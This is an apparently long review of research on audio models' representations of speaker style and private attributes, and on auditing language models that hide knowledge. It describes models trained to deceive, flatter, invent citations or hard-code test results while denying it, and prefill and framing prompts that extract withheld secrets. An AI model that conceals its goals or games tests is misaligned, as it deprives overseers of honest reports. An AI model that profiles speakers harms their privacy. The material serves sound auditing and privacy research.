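*Heard but Not Heeded* follows speaking style through this pipeline. It uses recordings of four speakers from Expresso, a corpus in which people read the same sentences in different styles, so the words cannot reveal the style. The seven styles studied are confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. The researchers trained linear probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth. They also asked each model to describe the tone briefly, and sorted the replies into categories by keyword.

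| Model | Probe, best encoder layer | Probe, first layer of language model | Probe, last layer of language model | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3% | 81.2% | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Chroma | 85.3% | not probed | not probed | 22.6% |

Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The fourth model, the Whisper encoder whose results were given earlier, has no language model to question.

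Qwen2-Audio retained almost all the information about speaking style through its last layer but gave the worst answers, recognizing only 1.2% of whispers. Qwen2.5-Omni lost more of that information across its layers but recognized 93.9% of whispers and 85.1% of laughing speech. A probe's accuracy near the output therefore does not predict how well the model can name the style.

Some of the gap between the probes' results and the models' answers comes from how they were tested. The probes learned from labeled examples and chose among seven styles, while the models described the tone in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni described some sad speech as "sleepy", which counted as wrong even though sad speech is often slow and quiet. The keyword list also has no category for default or enunciated speech, so "neutral" presumably counted as correct for both. If so, a model that always answered "neutral"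 would score 28.6% (two of seven styles), higher than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma.

The researchers conclude that style is lost before it reaches Chroma's language model, but this is unproven without probes on that model. Their evidence is that centered kernel alignment, which measures the similarity between sets of vectors, was close to 1 for recordings in different styles. But it was also at least 0.92 throughout Whisper's encoder, where probes worked well, and the researchers themselves warn that high similarity does not mean the information is absent.

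### Whether the answer follows the words or the voice

The researchers also measured what the answers depended on. Their ratio is

R = NMI(t, w) / [NMI(t, w) + NMI(t, e)],

where t is the tone the model reports, w is the sentence and e is the speaking style. NMI is normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For Qwen2-Audio, R is 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056), or 0.977, so its answers depended almost entirely on the words. (The researchers call R a leakage ratio, but it does not measure how well an attacker could recover an attribute.)

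The ratio is biased toward the words because there are many sentences and only seven styles. If each sentence occurred only once, the sentence would be enough to identify the model's answer, even if the model had answered at random. To check this effect, the researchers sorted the sentences into seven groups by vocabulary and recalculated R.

| Model | R, individual sentences | R, seven groups of sentences | Sentences given the same tone in all seven styles |
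|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.977 | 0.787 | 30.5% |
| Chroma | 0.844 | 0.318 | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.272 | 0.020 | 0.6% |

The models stay in the same order, but Chroma now appears to depend mostly on the voice instead of the words. The second version probably errs in the other direction, because sorting by vocabulary loses much of what makes a sentence sound happy or angry. The last column avoids both problems. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including whispered and laughing, while Qwen2.5-Omni's answers nearly always changed with the delivery.

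*Heard but Not Heeded* attributes this difference to training. Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to generate speech, which requires control over how words sound, while Qwen2-Audio learned only to produce text. The two models have nearly identical encoders but different projectors and language models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training task.

The researchers also retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector to make the style easier to read and the words harder. R barely changed, from 0.977 to 0.979. They conclude that a linear projector cannot separate style from words. But a probe could already read the style after the original projector, so the problem is more likely that the language model, which they did not retrain, had never learned to use the style.

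### When the text contradicts the voice

Qwen2-Audio does much better with gender, answering correctly 87.8% of the time in the test by Glazer and colleagues described earlier, so its answers can reflect information about the voice. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested what happens when the accompanying text contradicts the voice, for example when a transcript describes a female speaker as a man. Across six audio models and conflicts over emotion, gender and sarcasm, the answers followed the text 78% of the time on average.

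In Qwen2-Audio, a linear probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from layer 13 of the encoder onward, and the projector did not remove the information. Using gradients, the researchers estimated that the text influenced the answer about 18 times as much as the audio did. They tried to correct this by multiplying the audio vectors by up to five, but no multiplier made the answers follow the voice, and the largest reduced the model's accuracy on the underlying task from 100% to 10%.

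Reducing the text's influence worked better. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier parts of its input. When the researchers blocked attention from each newly generated word to the false claim in layers 10 to 21, the share of free-form answers that followed the claim fell from 100% to 38%. The model could therefore use the information about gender once the claim had less influence, which a probe alone could not have shown.

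A different block, tested on multiple-choice questions, stopped the position where the answer appears from drawing directly on the claim. It had no effect, and the model still followed the text 98% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues explain that information from the claim had already passed to the words of the question and the options, so it could still reach the answer position through them.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested whether audio models gain anything from the voice. It compared them with cascades, which transcribe speech with Whisper and give only the transcript to a text model. On emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the best cascade was right 51.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 43.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 39.8% for Ultravox, an open audio model. These systems use different language models, which accounts for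 some of the gap, but access to the voice gave none of the audio models a clear advantage.

Billa then used *LEACE*, the linear erasure method described earlier, on nine layers of Ultravox's language model.

| What was erased | Directions removed | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 37.7% | 53.2% |
| Text | 159 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Random directions | 159 | 18.9% | 51.2% |

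Pitch and loudness were still partly readable in the last layer, but Ultravox hardly depended on the directions that carried them. Other features of the voice may have mattered more. After text erasure, scores were near zero, although guessing whether someone is being sarcastic should be right about half the time, so the edited model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Erasing random directions did much less damage, so the failure was specific to erasing the text.

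In Qwen2-Audio, erasing pitch and loudness lowered the emotion score by 18 points, from 43.5% to 25.5%, but erasing random directions lowered it by 24 points. Billa advises caution about concluding that the model used pitch and loudness, because any disturbance seems to harm answers about emotion.

### Readable at the last layer

If a probe can still read an attribute from the language model's last layer but the model answers incorrectly, the fault may lie in how the model turns that layer into an answer. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Does the Sound Go?* by connecting five audio encoders in turn to the same small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. With a small Whisper encoder, a probe on the encoder recognized emotions in one speech corpus 59% of the time, while the whole model chose the right answer 28% of the time. On another corpus, the figures were 69% and 58%. The largest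 gap was for musical instruments, at 97% against 14%. Probes on the language model's last layer were also much more accurate than its answers.

The researchers then retrained only the output weights for the answer letters, about 10,000 to 26,000 numbers per task, and kept everything else frozen. Accuracy rose by 30 to 42 points on average, depending on the encoder. They take this as causal evidence that the last step can be the main bottleneck.

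The model's score for an answer letter a is w_a · h, where h is the model's final vector and w_a is the letter's output weight vector. Training w_a while h stays fixed amounts to fitting a linear probe to h, with the letters as labels. The experiment therefore mostly repeats the probe result. It shows that a small change can make the model report information that a probe can read from h, but not that the original model used it.

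How much an attacker can learn about a speaker also depends on which stage of the pipeline they examine. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) trained a classifier to recover several attributes at different stages and tried to mask selected ones. How much leaked and how well the masking worked both varied with the stage and the attribute. A developer who hides emotion in the encoder's output therefore cannot assume that the same method would hide age, or work equally well inside the language model.

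A cascade that passes on only a transcript avoids most of this exposure. He, Qi and colleagues warn that processing speech directly, instead of transcribing it first, adds risks such as identifying speakers and making biased decisions about them. A model that uses tone poorly may still be very good at recognizing gender, so poor use of tone gives little reassurance.

### Asking the model directly

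The simplest attack on an audio model is to ask it about the speaker. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models and 22,064 clips, asking about age, gender, education, income, social class, accent, weight and health. Most clips came from public lectures whose speakers had published biographies, and other datasets supplied labels for age, weight and health. The prompt told the model to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and to judge only by the sound of the voice.

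Another language model graded each reply for accuracy and for refusal. The table gives results for two attributes.

| Model | Gender correct | Gender refused | Income correct | Income refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 95.28% | 0.00% | 15.72% | 0.00% |
| MERaLION | 96.44% | 0.00% | 51.74% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 96.36% | 0.19% | 61.19% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.12% | 1.55% | 6.62% | 61.12% |
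| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.87% | 1.23% | 34.58% | 46.33% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 4.26% | 63.44% | 0.05% | 94.17% |

The nine models that Wang and colleagues class as open were right about gender 92.89% of the time on average and refused in 0.62% of cases. GPT-4o-Audio was right 4.26% of the time. An appendix names the smaller GPT-4o-mini-audio instead, so it is unclear which version they tested. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

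### Refusing and being unable to answer

The grading rules count every refusal as wrong. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy a, its score is

(1 − r) × a.

A low score can therefore mean frequent refusals, poor answers or both. On income, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.58% and Qwen3-Omni-Flash 61.19%. But Gemini answered only 53.67% of the time and refused the rest. When it did answer, it was right 64% of the time (34.58 / 53.67), compared with 61% for Qwen3-Omni-Flash. Gemini may have refused the harder clips, so these figures do not show which model is better at inferring income.

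GPT-4o-Audio did not refuse 36.56% of the questions about gender, but only 11.7% of those replies were right (4.26 / 36.56), far below the 50% expected from chance. If the replies were guesses between male and female, an attacker could reverse them and be right 88% of the time, just as with a classifier whose equal error rate is above 50%. More likely, many replies described the voice without naming a gender, and the grader marked them wrong instead of counting them as refusals. Neither explanation suggests that the model lacks the information.

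The clearest evidence that refusals don't measure a model's ability comes from a defense that Wang and colleagues tried on six models. They added a short note to the prompt asking the model to respect privacy and avoid speculating about sensitive attributes. Qwen3-Omni-Flash had refused almost no questions about income before, but with the note it refused all of them. Its weights were the same, so it kept whatever ability it had to infer income.

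The note barely changed the average refusal rate for gender across the six models, from 0.86% to 0.87%, but raised the rate for income from 27.76% to 99.93%. The models may not treat a speaker's gender as sensitive. Such a note gives almost no protection to someone whose voice reveals a gender they would rather keep private.

### Blind guesses

A model can also be right without using the recording. To measure this, Wang and colleagues asked the same questions with empty audio. For a question q and an answer c, their blind bias rate is

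BBR(q, c) = (number of replies giving answer c with empty audio) / (number of replies).

They compared this rate with how often the model gave the same answer to real recordings. If the two are about equal, the recording probably made little difference. The researchers found that MERaLION's answers stayed close to its blind guesses, including on income. Yet its 51.74% accuracy on income was the second highest of the 13 models, so a relatively high score can come largely from favoring a common answer.

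Qwen3-Omni-Flash's answers did change with the audio, which is better evidence that it used the recording. But it may have used something other than the voice, such as the recording quality or the style of a formal lecture.

The researchers also tried to rule out clues in the words by giving the models only transcripts. The best scores were well below chance on most attributes. A model that guesses without information should score near chance, so the models probably often declined to guess. The test therefore does not show that the words were uninformative.

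The results for health are weak because most of the models scored between 43% and 50%. The recordings were sounds such as coughs and laughter, and the examples in the paper have two classes, healthy and ill. If the classes were equally common, these scores are no better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accent by 22.1 points, or 4.5 times, but lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income by 13.7 points. If the main results are for direct answers, this drop is impossible, because Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income there is only 1.98%. The changes would fit if the main results already include step-by-step reasoning. In that case, the scores above do not measure the accuracy of immediate answers.

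### What fine-tuning adds

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AudioPrivacy*, compared models before and after training them to profile speakers. They collected speech, singing, coughs, footsteps and other sounds from 1,000 people in China, who used their own phones. For attributes with categories, such as gender and region, their leakage score is

1 − (1 − F1 of the model) / (1 − F1 of always giving the most common answer),

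usually multiplied by 100. F1 here is the macro-F1 used earlier. For numerical attributes such as age, the score is the percentage by which the model's average error is lower than that of always answering with the middle of the range.

The table gives scores on speech from 100 people who were not in the training data. The separate classifiers are conventional speech models, each trained on one attribute.

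| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B as released | After fine-tuning | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 86.23 | 94.90 | 92.61 |
| Age | 0.00 | 37.78 | 32.00 |
| Region | 0.00 | 41.29 | 27.78 |
| Education | 0.00 | 28.39 | 8.51 |

The released model may have had information about age and region despite its zeros. But fine-tuning on labeled recordings from 800 people may instead have taught it to infer these attributes, since the conventional classifiers learned much of the same information from the audio. A test with few trainable parameters, as described earlier, would help settle the question.

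The fine-tuning took only three passes over the data and added small adapters to a model that anyone can download, so someone who wants to profile callers could do the same.

The scores are easy to misread because always giving the most common answer is a poor baseline. With equal numbers of men and women, this baseline has a macro-F1 of 1/3, while a coin flip has 1/2. A coin flip therefore gets a leakage score of 1 − (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.25, or 25 points. After fine-tuning, the model scored 31.54 for gender on footsteps and clapping, only slightly better than a coin flip.

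The numerical scores have a similar problem. MiMo-Audio, another model in the study, scored about 35 for shoulder width whether the recording contained speech, singing, coughs or footsteps. It probably gave a typical value each time, which scores better than guessing the middle of the range and doesn't require using the audio.

The fine-tuned model scored 34.48 when predicting a person's region from footsteps and clapping, not far below its 41.29 on speech. Random guessing among seven equally common regions would score about 11. Footsteps and clapping have no accent, so the model may have picked up regional differences in phones, rooms or floors. Those differences may also explain some of its success on speech.

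An attacker can also get more information from a model without training it. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) describes a system in which a language model guides the questions put to an audio model, then checks and combines the answers. The system inferred private attributes much better than simpler methods, partly because it corrected false details that audio models tend to invent in long answers. A benchmark with one question per clip may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could learn.

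### Personal facts in writing

Wang and colleagues credit *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) with showing that language models can infer an author's personal attributes from text alone. Earlier work on privacy in language models had mostly examined whether they repeat private details from their training data, but a model can also infer facts about people who never appeared in that data. For example, someone who writes about a teenage daughter, a particular tram line and a night shift at the hospital suggests an age range, a city and a job without stating any of them. Later studies extended this kind of inference to images and audio.

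When a user types such clues into a text chat model, the vectors the model computes can expose them to others. Some services run a language model on an outside company's computers and try to protect the user's text by sending only shuffled internal vectors. *Hidden No More* presents an attack that reconstructs the original prompt almost perfectly, although the services' designers believed that reversing the shuffling was infeasible. The attacker can then use a second language model to infer the user's age and city from the recovered text, without knowing how the first model represents them. The paper instead proposes splitting the prompt among several computers so that none receives enough to rebuild it.

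The attack also bears on whether chat models form internal estimates of their users. If the vectors preserve nearly the whole prompt, they contain every clue in it, and a probe trained on enough labeled conversations could learn to infer the user's age from those clues. The probe's success would not show that the model had made the same inference. Comparing it with an equally simple probe trained on the text itself would be more informative, because any advantage from using the model's vectors would come from the model's processing.

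Even if the model estimates the user's age, the estimate may not affect its replies. To find out, researchers could shift the model's vectors from "younger" toward "older" and see whether, for example, its advice about savings changes. With text, researchers often do not know the truth about the user. This is one reason to train a model to hide a known fact, such as the user's gender, and then try to recover that fact from the model.

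## Eliciting knowledge that language models withhold

People who question a language model often have no record of the right answers, unlike researchers who probe a speech encoder. They can train the model to answer truthfully only about things they can judge for themselves.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the resulting problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its vectors, but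 nobody watching the video would see it.

An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's vectors and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in cases too complicated for them to judge. But two very different reporters could do perfectly in this training:

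- A direct translator turns what the predictor represents into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The translator answers from the predictor's vectors, and the simulator answers from the video. If the training labels are all correct, both reporters match every label and so have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. But if people mislabel ten of 1,000 training cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training favors the simulator.

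Translating between the predictor's concepts and a person's may also be difficult in itself. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. The center's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's vectors change, since a human simulator could ignore most of what those vectors contain. But a simulator could use the vectors as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible.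 Its answers would then vary with the vectors without revealing anything about the tampering.

Such counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often. To measure the failure rate, researchers need model organisms, which are models whose hidden knowledge they already know.

### Three planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of chat model to act on a fact while denying that they know it.

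- **A secret word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The 300 training conversations do not contain the word either, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
- **A hidden instruction.** Each prompt includes an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of characters. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. The model follows it but refuses to reveal what it says.
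- **The user's gender.** One version of the model treats every user as a woman and another treats every user as a man. When a user asks how much iron to take, the female version recommends 18 mg a day and the male version 8 mg. When a user asks about their own gender, both say they cannot tell.

The gender model learned one fixed assumption about users' gender and applies it to everyone, rather than inferring gender from what each user writes. Recovering that assumption is therefore simpler than finding out what an ordinary chat model has inferred about a particular person.

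Before trying to extract the secrets, the researchers checked that the models had learned them. They asked the gender models 400 questions with two possible answers, each correct for only one gender. They had the word models choose any word and give a hint about it, and they gave the instruction model encoded instructions that were not in its training data. All the models did much better than the untuned originals, and about as well as an original model given the secret in its prompt. So when an extraction method fails on one of these models, it has missed a secret the model had learned.

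### What the auditor had to work with

In each trial, a small language model acted as the auditor. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one extraction method, then guessed the secret. The researchers chose small auditors because people may one day have to audit models more capable than any they can trust. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for. It got one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction. GPT-4 scored the best of the five from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the real instruction.

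Like the attackers in speaker-privacy tests, the methods assume different levels of access. Black-box methods use only the model's input and output text. Prefilling writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Another method has the model write the user's next message, since it may have learned to keep secrets only in its own replies. Two others fill the prompt with examples of an assistant revealing secrets and make the model's choice of words more random.

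White-box methods read or change the model's internal vectors. The logit lens takes vectors from a middle layer and applies the model's final output step to them, which gives the words the model would favor if it stopped there. A simpler variant lists the words whose own vectors point in the most similar direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a vector down into a few active features out of many thousands, each with a short description of the text that activates it. To pick out the informative features, the researchers used

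score(f) = (average activation of f at the chosen words) × log(1 / d_f),

where d_f is how often feature f is active in ordinary text. A feature that is active nearly everywhere gets a low score. The last white-box method, fuzzing, adds random noise to the vectors in the hope of disrupting whatever keeps the secret hidden.

### Internal readings on ordinary questions

The researchers first used ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint or a question about desk posture. As a control, they applied the same white-box methods to the untuned model, which has no secret. The control results are in parentheses.

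| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Secret word | Hidden instruction (score) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1% | 23.7 | 51.8% |
| Logit lens words | 84.0% (19.4%) | 18.5 (13.3) | 68.2% (51.5%) |
| Words most similar to the vectors | 85.1% (29.9%) | 48.8 (27.4) | 55.7% (49.3%) |
| Descriptions of features | 62.4% (19.0%) | 19.9 (6.0) | 85.4% (50.0%) |
| Words most similar to the features | 84.7% (8.9%) | 35.0 (14.2) | 57.6% (42.4%) |

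The control shows that the useful information came from the secret-keeping models, not from the tools or the prompts. The exception is the hidden instruction, where similar words from the untuned model, which could already decode some Base64, raised the score from 23.7 to 27.4.

The control also shows that irrelevant information misled the auditor. Its success rate on the secret word fell from 42.1% to 19.4% when it received logit lens words from the untuned model, although it could have ignored them and relied on the hints. A better auditor might therefore perform better with the same readings.

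No single method was best for all three secrets. Feature descriptions worked best for gender but worst for the secret word. Someone auditing a model with an unknown secret would not know in advance which method's result to believe.

### Direct questions and pre-started replies

The second set of prompts was meant to make the models reveal their secrets, for example by claiming that the game was over or that a developer needed the answer. The models mostly refused, and their refusals contained no hints.

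| Method | Secret word | Hidden instruction (score) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Best white-box reading | 4.1% | 52.2 | 87.0% |
| Fuzzing | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Examples of revealed secrets | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| Pre-started reply | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| Pre-started user message | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

Prefilling probably works because the models learned to begin their replies with a refusal. If the reply already begins with "The gender I've concluded for you is:", the most natural continuation is an answer. The gender results are averages over the female and male versions, so a phrase that made both versions output "female" would score only 50%.

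The wording of the opening matters a great deal, however. The researchers tried ten openings on a separate set of prompts. For the gender models, success ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, and they used the best opening in the main test. They could identify it because they knew the answer. An auditor who did not would have seen ten openings give conflicting answers, several no more accurate than chance. For the hidden instruction, all ten scored at least 98, so this problem did not arise.

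Every method mostly failed to elicit the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the way they trained the model, which strongly suppressed the English word, and they had more success when they combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language. The white-box methods had a different difficulty, because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and the secret may then hardly appear in the vectors.

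In an earlier version of their work, the researchers trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This left patterns in the vectors that pointed toward the secret regardless of what the model was doing, which made white-box methods look unrealistically effective on the secret word. In the corrected version, unrelated chat outweighs the secret-related examples ten to one. Tests of white-box tools on narrowly trained models may overstate how well those tools would work elsewhere.

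All three secrets are also easy for a person to understand and check. They test whether a method can overcome a model's training to withhold something, but not whether it can translate knowledge that people could not evaluate. Translating such knowledge is the harder part of Christiano and colleagues' problem.

### Secrets that no researcher planted

Several Chinese companies train their models to avoid or deny facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used these models to test methods for extracting knowledge that had not been hidden for an experiment. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they contain knowledge missing from their usual answers.

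The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test. To establish the correct answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from repeated answers by GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics, and had another model verify the facts.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking improved the most. The researchers asked it each question ten times and counted a fact as known if more answers stated it than contradicted it. The model revealed 26% of the facts originally and 73% after fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects. These answers contained nothing about the censored topics, so they could not have taught the model the facts. Data that the censored models generated themselves mostly worked better than data from Western models, which also makes it unlikely that the facts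 came from outside the model.

The 73% is a share of GPT-4.1-mini's output, not of what the Qwen model knows. The missing 27% may include facts the Qwen model still withholds and others it never learned.

Two simple prompting methods also worked well. One put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. The other dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document that quoted a censored answer, criticized it, and then introduced the reply of an "Unbiased AI". Both methods greatly increased the number of correct facts that three larger models gave: DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Without either method, all three had honesty scores below 30 out of 100.

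Encouraging honesty accounts for only part of this improvement. Casademunt and colleagues found that random earlier conversations and fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset also made the answers more truthful. The censorship seems to weaken when the context or the weights differ from those the model had when it learned to censor. The methods are therefore useful against shallow training of this kind, but they may be less effective against a model that withholds information more robustly.

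Some results from the planted secrets did not carry over. Having the model write the user's message worked best on all three of Cywiński and colleagues' secrets when they asked directly, but here it lowered honesty below the baseline. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored answer to it. Sparse autoencoders found little beyond what was already in the text.

The researchers also tried to detect false answers without correcting them. They showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The censored models did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model to confess to its own errors worked for Qwen3-32B, but the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

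Linear probes trained on data unrelated to China could also detect false answers. Each training pair contained the same true statement, such as one about blue whales, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes came close to the models' own judgments for the smaller model but did worse for the larger one. Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem, because recognizing that a denial is false takes less knowledge than supplying the facts it leaves out.

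### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for, and Casademunt and colleagues knew which topics the models censored. Limited-parameter fine-tuning, described earlier, also needs examples of the suspected behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder situation, in which an AI agent investigates a model without knowing what is wrong with it.

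Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behavior from conversations that displayed it, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess to the behavior, either by having them imitate evasive replies or with a method called KTO, which also penalizes confessions. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

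The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under investigation and, in most tests, use one additional tool. At the end it listed ten possible behaviors, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is lenient because the other nine guesses can be wrong without penalty.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or plain text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
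| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the vectors toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Plain text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote many different inputs for the tool and returned all the results. The underlying tools were the same as those in the second row, so the improvement came from how they were used. When the agent had to write its own inputs for text completion, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. When it used prefilling, it often started the reply with words the model would probably have said anyway.

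Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce good evidence without making the agent's investigation more successful. Sometimes the tool distracts the agent. Steering models toward honesty often made them report faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults. In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to programming competitions, but the agent followed up with general questions about coding and puzzles and did not find the cheating.

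White-box tools did help in some cases. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For the version that had learned from documents and imitated evasive replies, the unaided agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs. It found the behavior in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a tool described below. It also succeeded in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper model, so access to the vectors wasn't necessary.

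How the researchers trained a model affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and taught to imitate evasive replies, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and with KTO. On the KTO models, no tool beat the unaided agent by more than 2.1 points. Plain text completion was especially effective on models trained on documents, probably because it led them to write more documents of the same kind. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a frontier model with a real hidden fault, so an average over all 56 is a poor estimate of how an audit of a frontier model would go.

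### Asking questions about the vectors

Most white-box tools return lists of words or features that someone still has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's vectors. An activation oracle is a copy of the original model with a small number of added weights. It receives a question, such as "What is the secret word?", along with several placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add a vector v from the model under study to the oracle's own vector h:

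h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can handle vectors from different layers.

The oracle's training set has about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about the instructions that the original model received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words before or after the point where the vectors came from. Karvonen and colleagues never trained the oracle on vectors from a secret-keeping model.

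On Cywiński and colleagues' models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the hidden instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52%, but beginning the user's message and letting the model complete it had scored about 97%. An oracle is therefore most useful when this kind of prompting fails to reveal what the model knows.

### Reading the text back

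An oracle may reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that, a shortcut known as text inversion. The answer can then be correct without showing what the model inferred. For instance, if the text contains hints about gold, the oracle can recover the hints and work out the answer itself.

To test whether an oracle can recover facts that are absent from a model's input, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, with details such as each person's favorite food. They then gave the model only a sentence stating a name and asked the oracle about that person. The sentence did not contain the answer, and the oracle had never seen the biographies. For the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a version without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. So oracles can recover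 some facts from a model's weights, though they miss most of them. Some of the failures may come from the models themselves, which answered open questions about the biographies with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

Oracles also give confident answers when they have little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce invented details and vague answers that could apply to almost anything. They had another model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle had to answer the question using vectors from the first part. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the first part's text alone. This and other changes raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still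 often invented details.

An oracle can also perform better than its accuracy suggests. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle whether a model was flattering its user, the oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". But the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct than when "No" was, giving an AUC of 0.83.

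Repeating a question helps to identify unreliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers from an oracle were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Out of 1,000 cases, an auditor using this filter would get about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, which is roughly 280 fewer correct answers than asking once would give.

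### An oracle that stops seeing one word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model being audited can make the oracle worse at finding that model's secret. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on vectors from each version. The effect was clearest in models that gave hints and had no unrelated chat in their training. For these models, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word.

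Each oracle failed only on the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When the researchers trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model could still find "moon" but gave "leaf" a low probability, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A linear probe on the oracle's own vectors could still identify the word far better than chance, and removing the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word again. The information had therefore reached the oracle, but training had changed how it was used.

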